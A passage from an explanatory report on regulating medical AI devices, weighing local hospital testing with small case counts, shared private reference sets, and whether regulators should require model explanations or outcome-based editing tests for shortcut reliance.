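But the recent cases are often stored at the hospitals that use the product, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024). A thorough audit may therefore need the manufacturer for access to the model's internals and the hospital for its patient data.

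Local testing is still worthwhile. Karin Dembrower, a breast radiologist quoted by the Karolinska Institutet (2026), says that all algorithms do very well in their manufacturers' own studies, and considers an independent evaluation in the intended setting essential. Small hospitals may not have enough cases for one. If a model detects 18 of 20 patients with a disease, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Afdideh and colleagues recommend replacing simple thresholds with confidence intervals when there are fewer than about 500 cases, which shows the uncertainty but doesn't reduce it.

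Editing tests don't need outcome data, so they are easier for a small hospital to run, although someone still has to mark where the finding is. Hospitals could also share a reference set, and Panakeia proposes a framework for a national one in its account of the Airlock. An independent body would have to keep the cases private, because they would be useless for testing if a developer trained on them.

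### Explanations or outcomes

Regulators could require manufacturers to explain how a model reaches its predictions, or only to show that the predictions are good. One argument for testing outcomes alone is that, according to participants in the Octopath workshop, patients generally care more about accuracy and their clinician's confidence than about how the AI works. Doctors also use some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. And a legal duty to explain could easily lead manufacturers to add saliency maps that look sensible whether or not the prediction is right.

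The argument for explanations is that outcomes are known late, and good outcomes can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut for as long as the shortcut works. Workshop participants also linked explainability to reducing bias and to accountability, since the clinician remains responsible for the diagnosis. Panakeia suggests explaining its slide-based predictions by the amounts of different tissues in the slide, which would give regulators numbers to track over time. However, another AI model measures those tissues, and its errors could affect the explanation.

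According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, an idea from its discussion paper. If the agency adopts it, the question will become more pressing, because monitoring will have to catch faults that earlier testing missed.

Requiring editing tests would be better than requiring explanations. The regulator needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so the manufacturer doesn't have to reveal its design, and each test produces a number that the regulator can limit by law. The tests also measure reliance directly, which most explanations don't. Their weakness is that a regulator can require them only for signals someone has thought of, such as scanner type, text markers and treatment devices.
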